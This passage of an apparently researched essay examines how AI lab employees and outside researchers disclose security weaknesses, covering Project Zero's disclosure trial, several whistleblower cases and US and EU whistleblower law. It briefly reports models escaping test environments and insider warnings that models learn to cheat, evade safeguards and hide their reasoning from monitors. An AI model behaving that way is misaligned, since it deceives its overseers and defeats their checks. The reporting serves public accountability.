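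Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the extra pressure on vendors but worried that a notice that didn't state a flaw's severity could cause unnecessary panic. He also pointed out that Google isn't neutral, because it benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. Ian McKellar replied in the comments that half the flaws then on the list were in Google's own products. By November 2026 Apple accounted for 33 of the 44 open entries, which makes Schneier's concern about Google's neutrality look more reasonable. But five of the six overdue entries were in Google's Android software or its Pixel phones, and Google had left two of them unfixed for 231 days. Google would presumably have left those entries out if it used the list only to embarrass competitors.

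Project Zero doesn't seem to have published an evaluation of the trial, but its lists contain enough data for a rough one. As of the latest updates, 84 reports with a known outcome had had their full 90 days, 38 from the Google Project Zero list for 2025 and 46 from the 2026 list. Vendors had fixed 61 of them (73%) within 90 days, compared with 84.5% in the decade before the trial. The early notices haven't obviously made vendors faster. They may not have made them slower either, because the sample is small and Project Zero has lately concentrated on chips and their drivers, which can take longer to fix.

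The lists contain even less evidence about the gap the trial was meant to close. Project Zero had marked 57 reports from 2026 as closed, but it knew when the first user's device had received protection in only 11 of those cases.

AI labs mostly lack the downstream companies that the trial is supposed to help. Willis concedes that early notices may bring unwelcome attention to vendors whose flaws "only they can address", and a lab that guards its own model weights is such a vendor. A notice about a lab would therefore have to be worthwhile solely for the pressure it puts on the lab. The worked example of theft risk suggested that a modest chance of success is enough to justify a notice, but Project Zero's figures are a reason for caution about how much pressure a bare notice creates. A credible notice about a leading lab's weights might create more, because it would be widely reported in the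 press, whereas hardly anyone outside the industry reads an entry about Radeon.

### William Saunders's testimony

No lab employee seems to have issued a notice in Project Zero's format, with a date and a deadline. But several have given public warnings, which varied a lot in how much they revealed.

William Saunders worked on OpenAI's technical staff for three years before he resigned. On 17 September 2024 he told a subcommittee of the US Senate that for long periods, flaws at the company would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" get past access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4 (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*).

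Of the layers, Saunders disclosed the vendor, the asset at risk and the severity. He also gave a rough count of the people who could have exploited the flaws, but he named no system and described no method. A spy could have learned that recruiting an ordinary engineer, rather than one of a few administrators, might have been enough. That information has some value, although an intelligence service interested in OpenAI had probably already considered the possibility. Saunders was also speaking about the past, so an attacker couldn't tell whether any of the flaws were still there.

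Describing the weakness in the past tense made the warning safer, but also easier for OpenAI to answer. Saunders predicted that OpenAI would say it was improving, and a company can say that about an old weakness without denying that it existed. To follow up, a senator would have had to ask what had changed since Saunders left. His claim still carried more weight than an anonymous post, because he made it under his own name and lying to Congress is a crime.

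He pressed Congress for a clear point of contact for insiders, legal protection for those who use it, outside testing before and after a model's release, and an independent oversight body. None of these measures would have fixed a particular flaw, but by then he could no longer check whether OpenAI had fixed it.

Saunders attached *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that he and other current and former employees of AI companies had signed. It contains something close to a rule of coordinated disclosure. The signatories accept that people who raise concerns should avoid "releasing confidential information unnecessarily", and that once a company has an adequate anonymous process for reaching its board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, employees should use that first. Until then, they say, employees should stay free to go to the public.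 The signatories don't specify who decides what is necessary, and an employee and a lab's lawyers would probably disagree.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces his posts at length in translation, and they mention no security system, failed control or skipped test.

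An attacker could have learned almost nothing from them. When Coxon wrote that a gamble like this shouldn't be launched from a private company's Slack, he was objecting to private companies making such a decision, not to Slack's security. Infobae, an Argentine news site, missed this when it later treated a break-in at Anthropic as proof that he was right.

Coxon wasn't reporting a specific weakness. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that it would cut corners later under the pressure to race. Stanciuc (2026) similarly says in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake.

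Axios counted over 115 million views of Coxon's post within about a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company did "not yet have a plan" for making superintelligent systems safe. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added that more senior employees are more concerned. Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

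Coxon's influence is hard to separate from that of other events. More than 1,300 lab employees had already signed a letter in July asking for tools to slow automated AI development, and the labs' models had broken out of their test environments over the summer. His posts also didn't name a specific problem for Anthropic to fix. If he had said that the lab had dropped a certain test, a manager could have run it the following week. A general warning puts pressure on the whole industry, which may be what Coxon wanted, but it probably won't help an employee who wants one weakness fixed.

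### The staff warnings of November 2026

In November 2026 Axios published warnings from inside OpenAI and Anthropic, based on more than two dozen sources, that unreleased models were becoming hard to control. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* describes two main concerns. The first is that rewarding models for passing tests during training can teach them to cheat and get round safeguards. The second is that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning, or give false explanations that satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the labs could fix these problems, and others wanted them to stop training new models.

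This was more specific than Coxon's statement, since it identified a kind of safety measure that was failing. It still gave criminals little they could use, because the models weren't public, so outsiders couldn't try to exploit the failure, and the danger came from the models themselves. The warnings may have helped thieves indirectly, since describing a secret model as frighteningly powerful also suggests that it is worth stealing. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, the unreleased models are reportedly far more capable than the public ones.

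Politicians reacted quickly. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz, who called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the next year. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* mentions a congresswoman's call to ban superintelligence, which echoed Sanders's proposal of 20 years in prison for anyone who develops it.

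In response, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed training a recent model to strengthen security. Both companies had already made these decisions, so the article can't have caused them. IBTimes UK also notes that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offer price for the first time that day, in premarket trading. The warnings may have contributed, but a single price movement can have many causes.

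### Cathedral and Anthropic

Saunders, Coxon and Axios's sources all published much less than they knew. Finders who have just broken into a lab have more details to sort through. Cathedral, a start-up a few months old, faced this task in October 2026. It told Anthropic that its own researchers had entered some of the lab's business systems. The Washington Post then obtained Cathedral's report, and Inc. Russia gives a detailed account of the Post's story.

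Cathedral's AI agents reached meeting transcripts, salary data, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models in less than 12 hours. They exploited flaws in business software that many other companies use. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said it hadn't reached customers' conversations with Claude or Anthropic's code or model weights.

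Cathedral notified the makers of the flawed software, and their names have stayed secret for security reasons. Project Zero would have published such names within a week, but its notices don't indicate how hard a flaw is to find or what an attack could achieve. In the Cathedral case, the public already knew that AI agents had found a way in within half a day and that it led to internal messages at a leading AI lab. If the names had also been public, attackers could have targeted the same products at thousands of other companies.

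Withholding the names keeps those companies from checking their own records for a similar break-in, because they don't know which product to check. Anthropic reconnected the affected services only after the vendors had confirmed the flaws were closed, which suggests the reason for withholding the names will weaken with time. Discourse, the forum company in the Hacktron case, identified itself in an advisory three days after the report.

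The two sides disagreed mostly about severity. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security. It also said Cathedral had broken the rules of its bug bounty programme by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with industry practice. These last two claims don't quite contradict each other, because a finder can look at very little data and still fail to report all of it.

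Anthropic's charge is serious if it is accurate. A finder can withhold details from the public, but the vendor needs a complete account to know what to check and fix. Similarly, an employee who opened a restricted folder to confirm a weakness should tell the lab, perhaps through a lawyer, because its security team may otherwise waste weeks looking for a thief.

Both companies also had money at stake. The OECD's *AI Military Cyber Startup Cathedral Launched with $1.4 Billion Valuation* (2026) describes Cathedral as a company founded by former employees of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, to build AI for US military cyber operations. It had raised $160 million. Inc. Russia reports that three federal agencies had recently signed contracts with it, and an anonymous senior official said the report had circulated within the government and caused alarm. A frightening report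 is good publicity for a company that sells security to the government. Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares on the stock market, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, so it had an equally good reason to play down the break-in.

Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day. Infobae's reporter was unimpressed because Cathedral still had time to read salaries and transcripts.

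### One weakness in three sentences

An employee can test a draft statement one sentence at a time by asking what a thief would do differently after reading it. Suppose an employee of an invented lab is considering these three sentences:

1. "On 1 March an employee told the lab's executives that it guards the weights of its newest model badly, and asked for a repair by 1 September."
2. "About 800 people can copy the files, although only 40 need to."
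3. "The easiest copy to reach is in the evaluation team's backup folder, where large transfers don't set off an alarm."

Suppose too that a capable thief would need 14 months: one to choose which lab to target, six to recruit somebody with access, six to find the files and learn about the alarms, and one to copy the files. The first sentence might save the month spent choosing. The second might halve the recruitment time, because almost any employee will do. The third would cut the search for files and alarms from six months to perhaps one.

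| Published | Months the thief still needs | Months saved by the last sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 | |
| Sentence 1 | 13 | 1 |
| Sentences 1 and 2 | 10 | 3 |
| All three | 5 | 5 |

The invented numbers matter less than how much each sentence helps the thief compared with everyone else. The third sentence saves the thief the most time and is useless to a customer or a senator, who can't move the folder or fix the alarm. The lab's engineers need it, so it belongs only in the private report.

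Publishing the first sentence does little harm, and it gives officials and journalists enough to ask the lab about. Its drawback is that the date could prompt a spy at the lab to hurry unless alarms and limits on copying are already in place. The employee could leave the date out, but then nobody outside would know when the lab had missed it.

The second sentence is the difficult one. It turns a complaint into a claim that an inspector could check, and it shows how far the lab is from what it needs. But it also helps with recruitment, and it may identify the employee if few people know the figure of 800. "Far more people than necessary can copy the files" would raise the same question with less risk, and the employee could give the exact figures to a regulator. Saunders took a middle course by speaking of hundreds of engineers, and he was describing the past.

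The same standard leads to a different result for a skipped safety test. An employee could report that the lab released a model without the biological weapons test it had promised, include the date of the decision and the reason managers gave, and hold back only the questions that the model answers but shouldn't.

### The price of vagueness

Outsiders usually can't check a statement that is safe to publish. If the employee publishes only the first of the three sentences, the lab can dismiss it, as Intel dismissed Ferguson's claim.

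Readers may also suspect that a warning is advertising. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had stopped what it believed was a Chinese state-sponsored group from using Claude to hack a small number of targets. In *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing*, Jones (2025) argued that such announcements help the company's reputation, but noted that some people had criticised this one as vague. She also cited Australian academics who found that vague or repetitive disclosures can make consumers sceptical. Their finding concerned companies disclosing their own failings, so it may not apply to warnings from employees. Still, sceptics have dismissed talk of AI's dangers as a way to make the products seem all-powerful, and Coxon seems to have expected that reaction, since he wrote that his warning was not "a marketing stunt."

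Coxon had better evidence of his sincerity than his own word. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gave up what was probably a large sum. Hubinger and Marks then supported parts of his account under their own names while they still worked there. This evidence shows that the warning was sincere and that well-placed colleagues agreed with it, without revealing anything an attacker could use, though they could all still be wrong. The number of Axios's sources is similarly useful, but readers have to trust Axios that the sources are independent and in a position to know.

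An outside expert who has seen the details can help readers judge a warning without making those details public. The Washington Post asked Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, to review Cathedral's findings. He called the findings significant and said Anthropic could have done much better, without naming the vendors or explaining the attack. This gave readers who trusted neither Cathedral nor Anthropic the judgement of someone who had read the evidence and worked for neither.

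An employee could ask for the same kind of review, with the expert publishing only a verdict on how serious the weakness is. The expert would need to handle the files carefully and would ideally have no stake in the lab or its competitors. Stamos doesn't fully meet that last condition, because he works at another AI company. The employee would also be showing an outsider the lab's confidential information, a difficulty Cathedral didn't face because it was sharing its own report.

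## Legal protection for the person who reports

An employee who shows a lab's confidential files to an outside expert may be breaking a contract, and possibly the law. People who look for security flaws in other companies' systems used to face similar risks, but many companies and US federal prosecutors have since promised not to take legal action against them if they follow certain rules.

### What protects an outside finder

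Many vendors promise not to sue people who follow their disclosure rules, a promise that lawyers call a safe harbour. The project disclose.io publishes model wording that companies can copy. Under that wording, the vendor treats the research as authorised under anti-hacking law, gives up claims under the US copyright rules against breaking digital locks, and suspends any terms of use that would forbid the testing. Such a promise might have reassured Niels Ferguson about publishing the details of Intel's flaw.

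Bug bounty terms often include such a promise, but it normally covers only the systems and methods that the terms allow. Hacktron had tested a forum that OpenAI's programme excluded, so it couldn't rely on one. OpenAI also couldn't have promised anything on behalf of Discourse, which hosted the forum.

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. To qualify, a finder must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make such systems or their users safer. Looking for flaws to extort money from a system's owner doesn't count. The policy restrains only federal prosecutors, so a vendor can still sue and a state can still prosecute under its own law.

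These protections help people whom a company might accuse of breaking into its systems, but an employee with permission to read a file hasn't broken in. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police sergeant hadn't violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when he took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. By the same reasoning, an employee who opens an email they are entitled to read commits no crime under the Act, even if they are collecting evidence.

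The employee's legal trouble starts when they pass the information on. A safe harbour suspends a website's terms of use but not an employment contract, and bounty programmes usually exclude staff. The Justice Department's policy doesn't cover the theft of trade secrets, a separate crime for which the FBI investigated Michael Lynn.

Employees still have a duty of confidentiality after they leave a lab, and the lab may ask them for further promises when they go. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

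Federal trade-secret law has one exception for people who report wrongdoing. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) explains that a worker may give a trade secret to a lawyer or a government official, or file it under seal in court. Giving it to a competitor, the media or the public remains illegal. The exception doesn't cover giving it to an independent security expert of the kind who reviewed Cathedral's findings, unless the expert is also a lawyer or an official. The worker must also be reporting a suspected violation of law, and guarding model weights badly may be alarming but legal.

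### The European rule on going public

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) protects people who learn of a breach of EU law through their work and report it. Its Article 15, headed *Public Disclosures*, is probably the closest that any law comes to coordinated disclosure. It works like this:

1. The employee reports to the employer and to a public authority, or directly to the authority. Telling only the employer isn't enough.
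2. Whoever receives the report should acknowledge it within seven days.
3. The employer then has up to three months to tell the employee what it has done. The authority also has three months, or six if it can justify the delay.
4. If nobody has taken appropriate action by then, the employee can publish and stay protected from retaliation.

An employee who reports to both the employer and the authority on 1 March, and gets both acknowledgements on 8 March, could publish after 8 June, or after 8 September if the authority needs six months instead of three. The shorter wait is close to Project Zero's 90 days. An employee who reports to the employer first, and goes to the authority only after three months, would have to wait until mid-September or mid-December.

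The employee can publish at once if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public, for example because it could cause irreversible damage. They can also publish without first reporting to the authority if doing so would risk retaliation, or if the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively. The Directive's examples of the second case are that the authority may be colluding with the wrongdoer or that evidence may be destroyed.

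The exception works better for warnings about a dangerous model that a lab is about to release without a promised test than for warnings about badly guarded model weights. Publicity might stop the release and would give a thief little help. An employee could argue that the exception also covers badly guarded weights, because their theft would be almost impossible to reverse, but publishing the details could cause that theft.

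Project Zero's rule is easier to apply than the Directive's, because the vendor and the finder can both check whether a fix exists on day 90. The Directive's test is whether anyone took "appropriate action", and its preamble says only that objective criteria should decide this. An employee has to make that judgement before publishing, and a court may disagree a year later, after the employee has lost their job.

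The Directive also limits how much an employee can safely reveal. It protects them from liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement only if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach they were reporting. In the invented lab with the unguarded backup folder, an employee could plausibly argue that the public needed to know far too many people can copy the weights, but would find it hard to argue the same about the folder's location. The protection also covers how the employee obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime, so reading a permissions list is much safer than copying the model as proof.

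### AI Act breaches since August 2026

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to anyone who reports a breach of the Act. The AI Office launched its reporting tool before this protection took effect. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* quotes the European Commission's warning that protection against retaliation would start only on 2 August 2026. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* reports that Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), argued that the EU's existing whistleblowing rules on product safety might already cover some concerns about AI.

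The AI Office's powers to investigate and penalise the makers of general-purpose models took effect on the same date, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. An employee's report now goes to a body that can act on it. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* says the office will confirm receipt within seven working days, decide within 14 whether the case falls within its powers, and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. Someone who reported a skipped test on 3 August 2026 should have had feedback by mid-November, but in exceptional circumstances could be waiting until February 2027. No lab employee seems to have publicly relied on Article 15.

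Such an employee might still not be protected. The Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so weak security around an unreleased model may not be a breach. The AI Office also prefers to begin with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", according to Wilson Sonsini. If its talks with the lab start in month two and are still going in month six, the employee has to guess whether a court would consider them appropriate action.

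A directive also takes effect through each country's own laws, and some countries may be late in adding the AI Act to theirs, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The protection covers contractors and suppliers as well as employees, according to the same site. But most people working on the leading models are in the United States. A worker in OpenAI's Dublin office could rely on an Irish court, whereas one in San Francisco can send a report to Brussels but would need American law to keep their job.

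### The SEC's 120 days

The SEC has its own waiting period, but its purpose differs from that of a disclosure deadline. When someone's original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays them between 10% and 30% of the money. Normally only the first person to supply the information gets the award, so an employee who told the company first would risk losing it to a colleague who went directly to the SEC.

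If an employee reports a fraud to the company and then to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC uses the date of the internal report. For example, an employee who tells the company on 1 March and the SEC on 15 June is treated as having reported before a colleague who went straight to the SEC on 1 April.

Auditors, compliance staff and senior managers face another 120-day rule. They usually can't collect an award for what they learn in their jobs, because the company pays them to deal with it. They become eligible 120 days after telling a suitable superior, so the period is usually a minimum wait for them, rather than the deadline most employees must meet to keep their place. In 2014 the SEC paid more than $300,000 to an employee in this position whose company had failed to act.

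Neither period ends in publication. The SEC wants companies to hear about problems early, and it wants to be told if they do nothing. The public may not learn of the case until the SEC announces a penalty.

An employee who waits to report to the SEC has less protection in the meantime. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that the ban on retaliation in the Dodd-Frank Act, the law behind the SEC's whistleblower programme, covers only people who have reported to the SEC. The older Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report fraud internally, but mostly at publicly traded companies.

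A warning about safety or security also has to be framed as a claim about investors before the SEC can use it. In 2024 OpenAI employees complained to the SEC about the company's confidentiality terms, which they said required them to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also argued that breaking public safety promises misled investors. Wilson and colleagues point out that this argument doesn't work against a lab that makes no such promises.

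### California's SB 53 and New York's labour law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies specifically to AI labs and protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This probably covers a member of the security team, but may not cover a product designer who happens to find an open folder of model weights.

A covered employee can report that the lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a "catastrophic" risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues think this threshold is too high, and note that courts haven't required a danger on that scale under federal whistleblower law.

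The employee can also report that the lab has violated SB 53 itself, which may be the more useful option. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the framework must describe how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. If a lab's framework requires two people to approve every copy of the weights, and an employee sees that nobody enforces this, the employee can report a violation without showing that a theft could kill 50 people. But a lab can make violations harder to prove by writing a vaguer framework.

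The report may go to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a colleague in a similar role who can investigate or correct the problem. The lab can't prohibit such reports by contract. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give the reporter monthly updates on its investigation and actions. Its officers and directors must see the reports and responses at least once a quarter.

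The monthly update under SB 53 resembles rain forest puppy's demand for regular contact, except that he could publish if the vendor stopped writing. A lab can send twelve updates saying it is still investigating, and the law does not protect an employee who then goes to a newspaper.

New York's general labour law covers dangers to public health and safety as well as illegal acts, and its steps follow an order similar to those for reporting a software flaw. An employee who wants to go to a public body must normally tell the employer first and allow a reasonable time to correct the problem. They can skip this if the danger is imminent and serious, or if they reasonably believe that their supervisor already knows and won't act. The last exception fits cases in which a manager has rejected a repair, and nothing in the software rules fits them as well.

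### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

No U.S. federal law specifically protects whistleblowers at AI companies. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bipartisan bill that Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would add such protection.

The bill defines an "AI security vulnerability" as any failure or lapse in security that could allow someone, including a foreign entity, to acquire advanced AI technology by theft or other means. This is much broader than the usual meaning of "vulnerability" in software. It would cover giving 800 people the ability to copy the weights, as well as a bug in the login system. The technology must be comparable to the best available at the time, so a warning about last year's model might not count.

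A skipped safety test has to fit a different definition, which requires that it break a federal law or amount to a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an AIWI analysis, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) propose deleting the words about responding. They argue that an employee would have to prove both the danger and the poor response, and that a lab could defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. They may be slightly overstating the problem, because the bill also protects an employee whose belief is reasonable but wrong. Still, someone who warns about poorly guarded weights wouldn't have to argue about the lab's response.

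Employees could take their information to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, any member of Congress, or a person at the lab with the authority to deal with it. They wouldn't have to report to the lab first or wait before going elsewhere. The list doesn't include the press, the public, other labs or non-profits such as AIWI. It also seems to leave out CERT/CC, which is part of a university and isn't a regulator.

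An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. Wilson and colleagues illustrate why the option of going to court matters with the case of John Barnett, who had warned about safety at Boeing. The department spent nearly four years investigating the complaint he filed under a similar law for aviation.

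A successful employee would get their job back and twice their lost pay, with interest. The bill doesn't say whether lost pay includes shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in shares. If a court counted only the cash, the doubled pay for one year would be between

2 × 0.43 × $557,000 = $479,000 and 2 × 0.56 × $557,000 = $624,000.

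The doubling would therefore roughly make up for the shares missing from that year's pay. It wouldn't replace shares from earlier years that the employee lost on dismissal, or any rise in their value, which at a fast-growing lab could be worth far more.

The same analysis finds other gaps. The bill covers employees and contractors but may not cover outside evaluators who test a model under an unpaid partnership with the lab. It stops a lab from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against a protected report, but doesn't forbid the lab from writing one that frightens people into silence. It also does nothing for foreign employees who would lose the right to stay in the country if they lost their jobs.

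Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to protect employees who go public if they have reported through other channels and got no adequate action within a reasonable period, if the danger is imminent and serious, or if reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation. This is close to Article 15 without the fixed deadlines, and it excludes classified information. Koch and Abra Ganz worked on this proposal and had also co-written the 2025 paper by Wilson and colleagues, which recommended a law that kept trade secrets from the public. The two positions are compatible if the employee discloses publicly that a weakness exists but keeps the technical details private.

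The bill has plenty of support but hasn't passed. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the responsible committee in favour of it. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the bill as still pending on 5 November.

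In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to start debating its version of the defence bill, short of the 60 votes needed, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers were still trying to add provisions to the final text. A new Congress with Democratic majorities meets on 3 January 2027. If the bill doesn't pass before then, it lapses and someone will have to reintroduce it.

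Some lab employees may already have more protection than the bill's supporters suggest. The National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026) describes two laws that protect employees of federal contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, including when they report it to members of Congress. OpenAI, Google and xAI all won Pentagon contracts in 2025. It is less clear whether a court would apply these laws to a danger unrelated to the contract.

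On 20 November 2026 President Trump ordered contractors to tell the White House immediately about any congressional request concerning their work with the executive branch. The order does not change the two laws. But if a senator responds to an employee's warning by asking the lab about its government work, the lab must tell the White House, which can instruct the lab to withhold documents the White House considers privileged.

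### Talking to the press or the public

| Law | Who may receive the report | Press or public |
|---|---|---|
| EU Directive | Employer, public authorities | Protected after the wait, or at once in the exceptions |
| SEC programme | The SEC | Not protected |
| California's SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, people at the lab | Not protected |
| New York labour law | Supervisor, public bodies | Not protected |
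| Federal contractor laws | Congress, certain officials and managers | Not protected |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Congress, regulators, law enforcement, people at the lab | Not protected |

None of the US laws in the table therefore protects an employee of an American lab who takes a warning to a newspaper or posts it online. This applies even if the warning is true, the lab has ignored it for a year and the employee reveals no technical details. The lack of protection doesn't make every public statement illegal. Jacob Coxon revealed no evident secrets and had already resigned, so Anthropic had little to sue him for and couldn't fire him, but an employee who wants to keep the job is in a much weaker position.

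Gitau and colleagues call it unprecedented for a US law to let employees go directly to the public. That may be true of private companies, but federal employees have had this right for decades, except for classified information and anything else that a law specifically forbids them to reveal. In 2003 Robert MacLean, an air marshal, learned that his agency planned to take marshals off overnight flights to save money on hotels, soon after a warning about hijackings. He complained internally without success, then told a reporter. The agency dropped the plan after members of Congress protested, but it fired MacLean in 2006 for revealing sensitive security information. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the federal whistleblower protection law could cover his disclosure.

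MacLean described a gap that hijackers could have used, but the agency closed it with one decision before anyone exploited it. Managers at a lab could likewise reinstate a cancelled safety test, but they can't reverse a theft of model weights.

### James Glenn and Cisco

James Glenn worked in Denmark for NetDesign, a company that sold Cisco's products. In 2008 he found that someone with access to one part of Cisco's video surveillance software could take over the whole system, watch or switch off the cameras, and perhaps reach the rest of the customer's network. He sent Cisco a detailed report that October, and NetDesign dismissed him the following March.

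Two years after his report, he realised that Cisco hadn't fixed the software and that Los Angeles International Airport was using it, and he alerted the FBI. In 2011 he sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf when a supplier has cheated it, and keep part of any money recovered. He argued that Cisco had sold federal and state agencies a security product it knew to be insecure.

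A lawsuit of this kind begins under seal, which means the person who brings it must keep it secret for at least 60 days while the government investigates. Judges often extend the period, and Glenn's case stayed sealed until 2019. The seal worked like a disclosure embargo with no deadline, and it was meant to protect the investigation rather than the people using the cameras.

Cisco told customers to upgrade in July 2013, almost five years after Glenn's report, and kept selling older versions until September 2014. In July 2019 it agreed to pay $8.6 million, about a fifth of it to Glenn and his lawyers. Cisco said there was no evidence that anyone had broken into customers' video because of the flaw.

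Glenn succeeded because governments had bought the product. An AI lab that sells to the US government while concealing that its security falls short of the contract could face a similar claim. A lab that guards its weights badly but has made the government no false promises would have nothing to repay. A thief could also have copied several generations of models in the time Cisco took to warn its customers.

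### Peiter Zatko and Twitter

Peiter Zatko, known as Mudge, became Twitter's head of security in November 2020. He had once belonged to the same hacker group as Chris Wysopal, who helped write the 2002 proposal for responsible disclosure. Zatko says he warned Twitter's executives that the company's security was poor, and says they misled the board about it. Twitter fired him in January 2022. The company said the reasons were ineffective leadership and poor performance.

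In July 2022 Zatko sent a complaint to the SEC, the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice, with help from the non-profit Whistleblower Aid. He alleged that about half of Twitter's employees had access to sensitive live systems and user data, and that many of its servers ran outdated software. Copies also went to Congress, where the Washington Post and CNN obtained the complaint. They reported on it on 23 August, about seven weeks after he filed it, and he testified to the Senate three weeks later.

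In June 2022, Twitter agreed to pay Peiter Zatko, its former security chief, about $7 million for lost pay, according to The Wall Street Journal. The agreement barred him from talking publicly about his time at the company but allowed complaints to the government and testimony to Congress. He could therefore make his allegations public through those channels without giving an interview. An AI employee could use the same route but would lose control over which details came out, because a congressional office that receives a complaint can pass it on.

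Twitter called the complaint inaccurate and opportunistic. Elon Musk, who was trying to get out of buying the company, added Zatko's allegations to his court case but completed the purchase in October. No agency seems to have announced a penalty based on the complaint. Zatko went to work for CISA the following year. It is hard to tell from the public record whether Twitter reduced the number of employees with access to its live systems.
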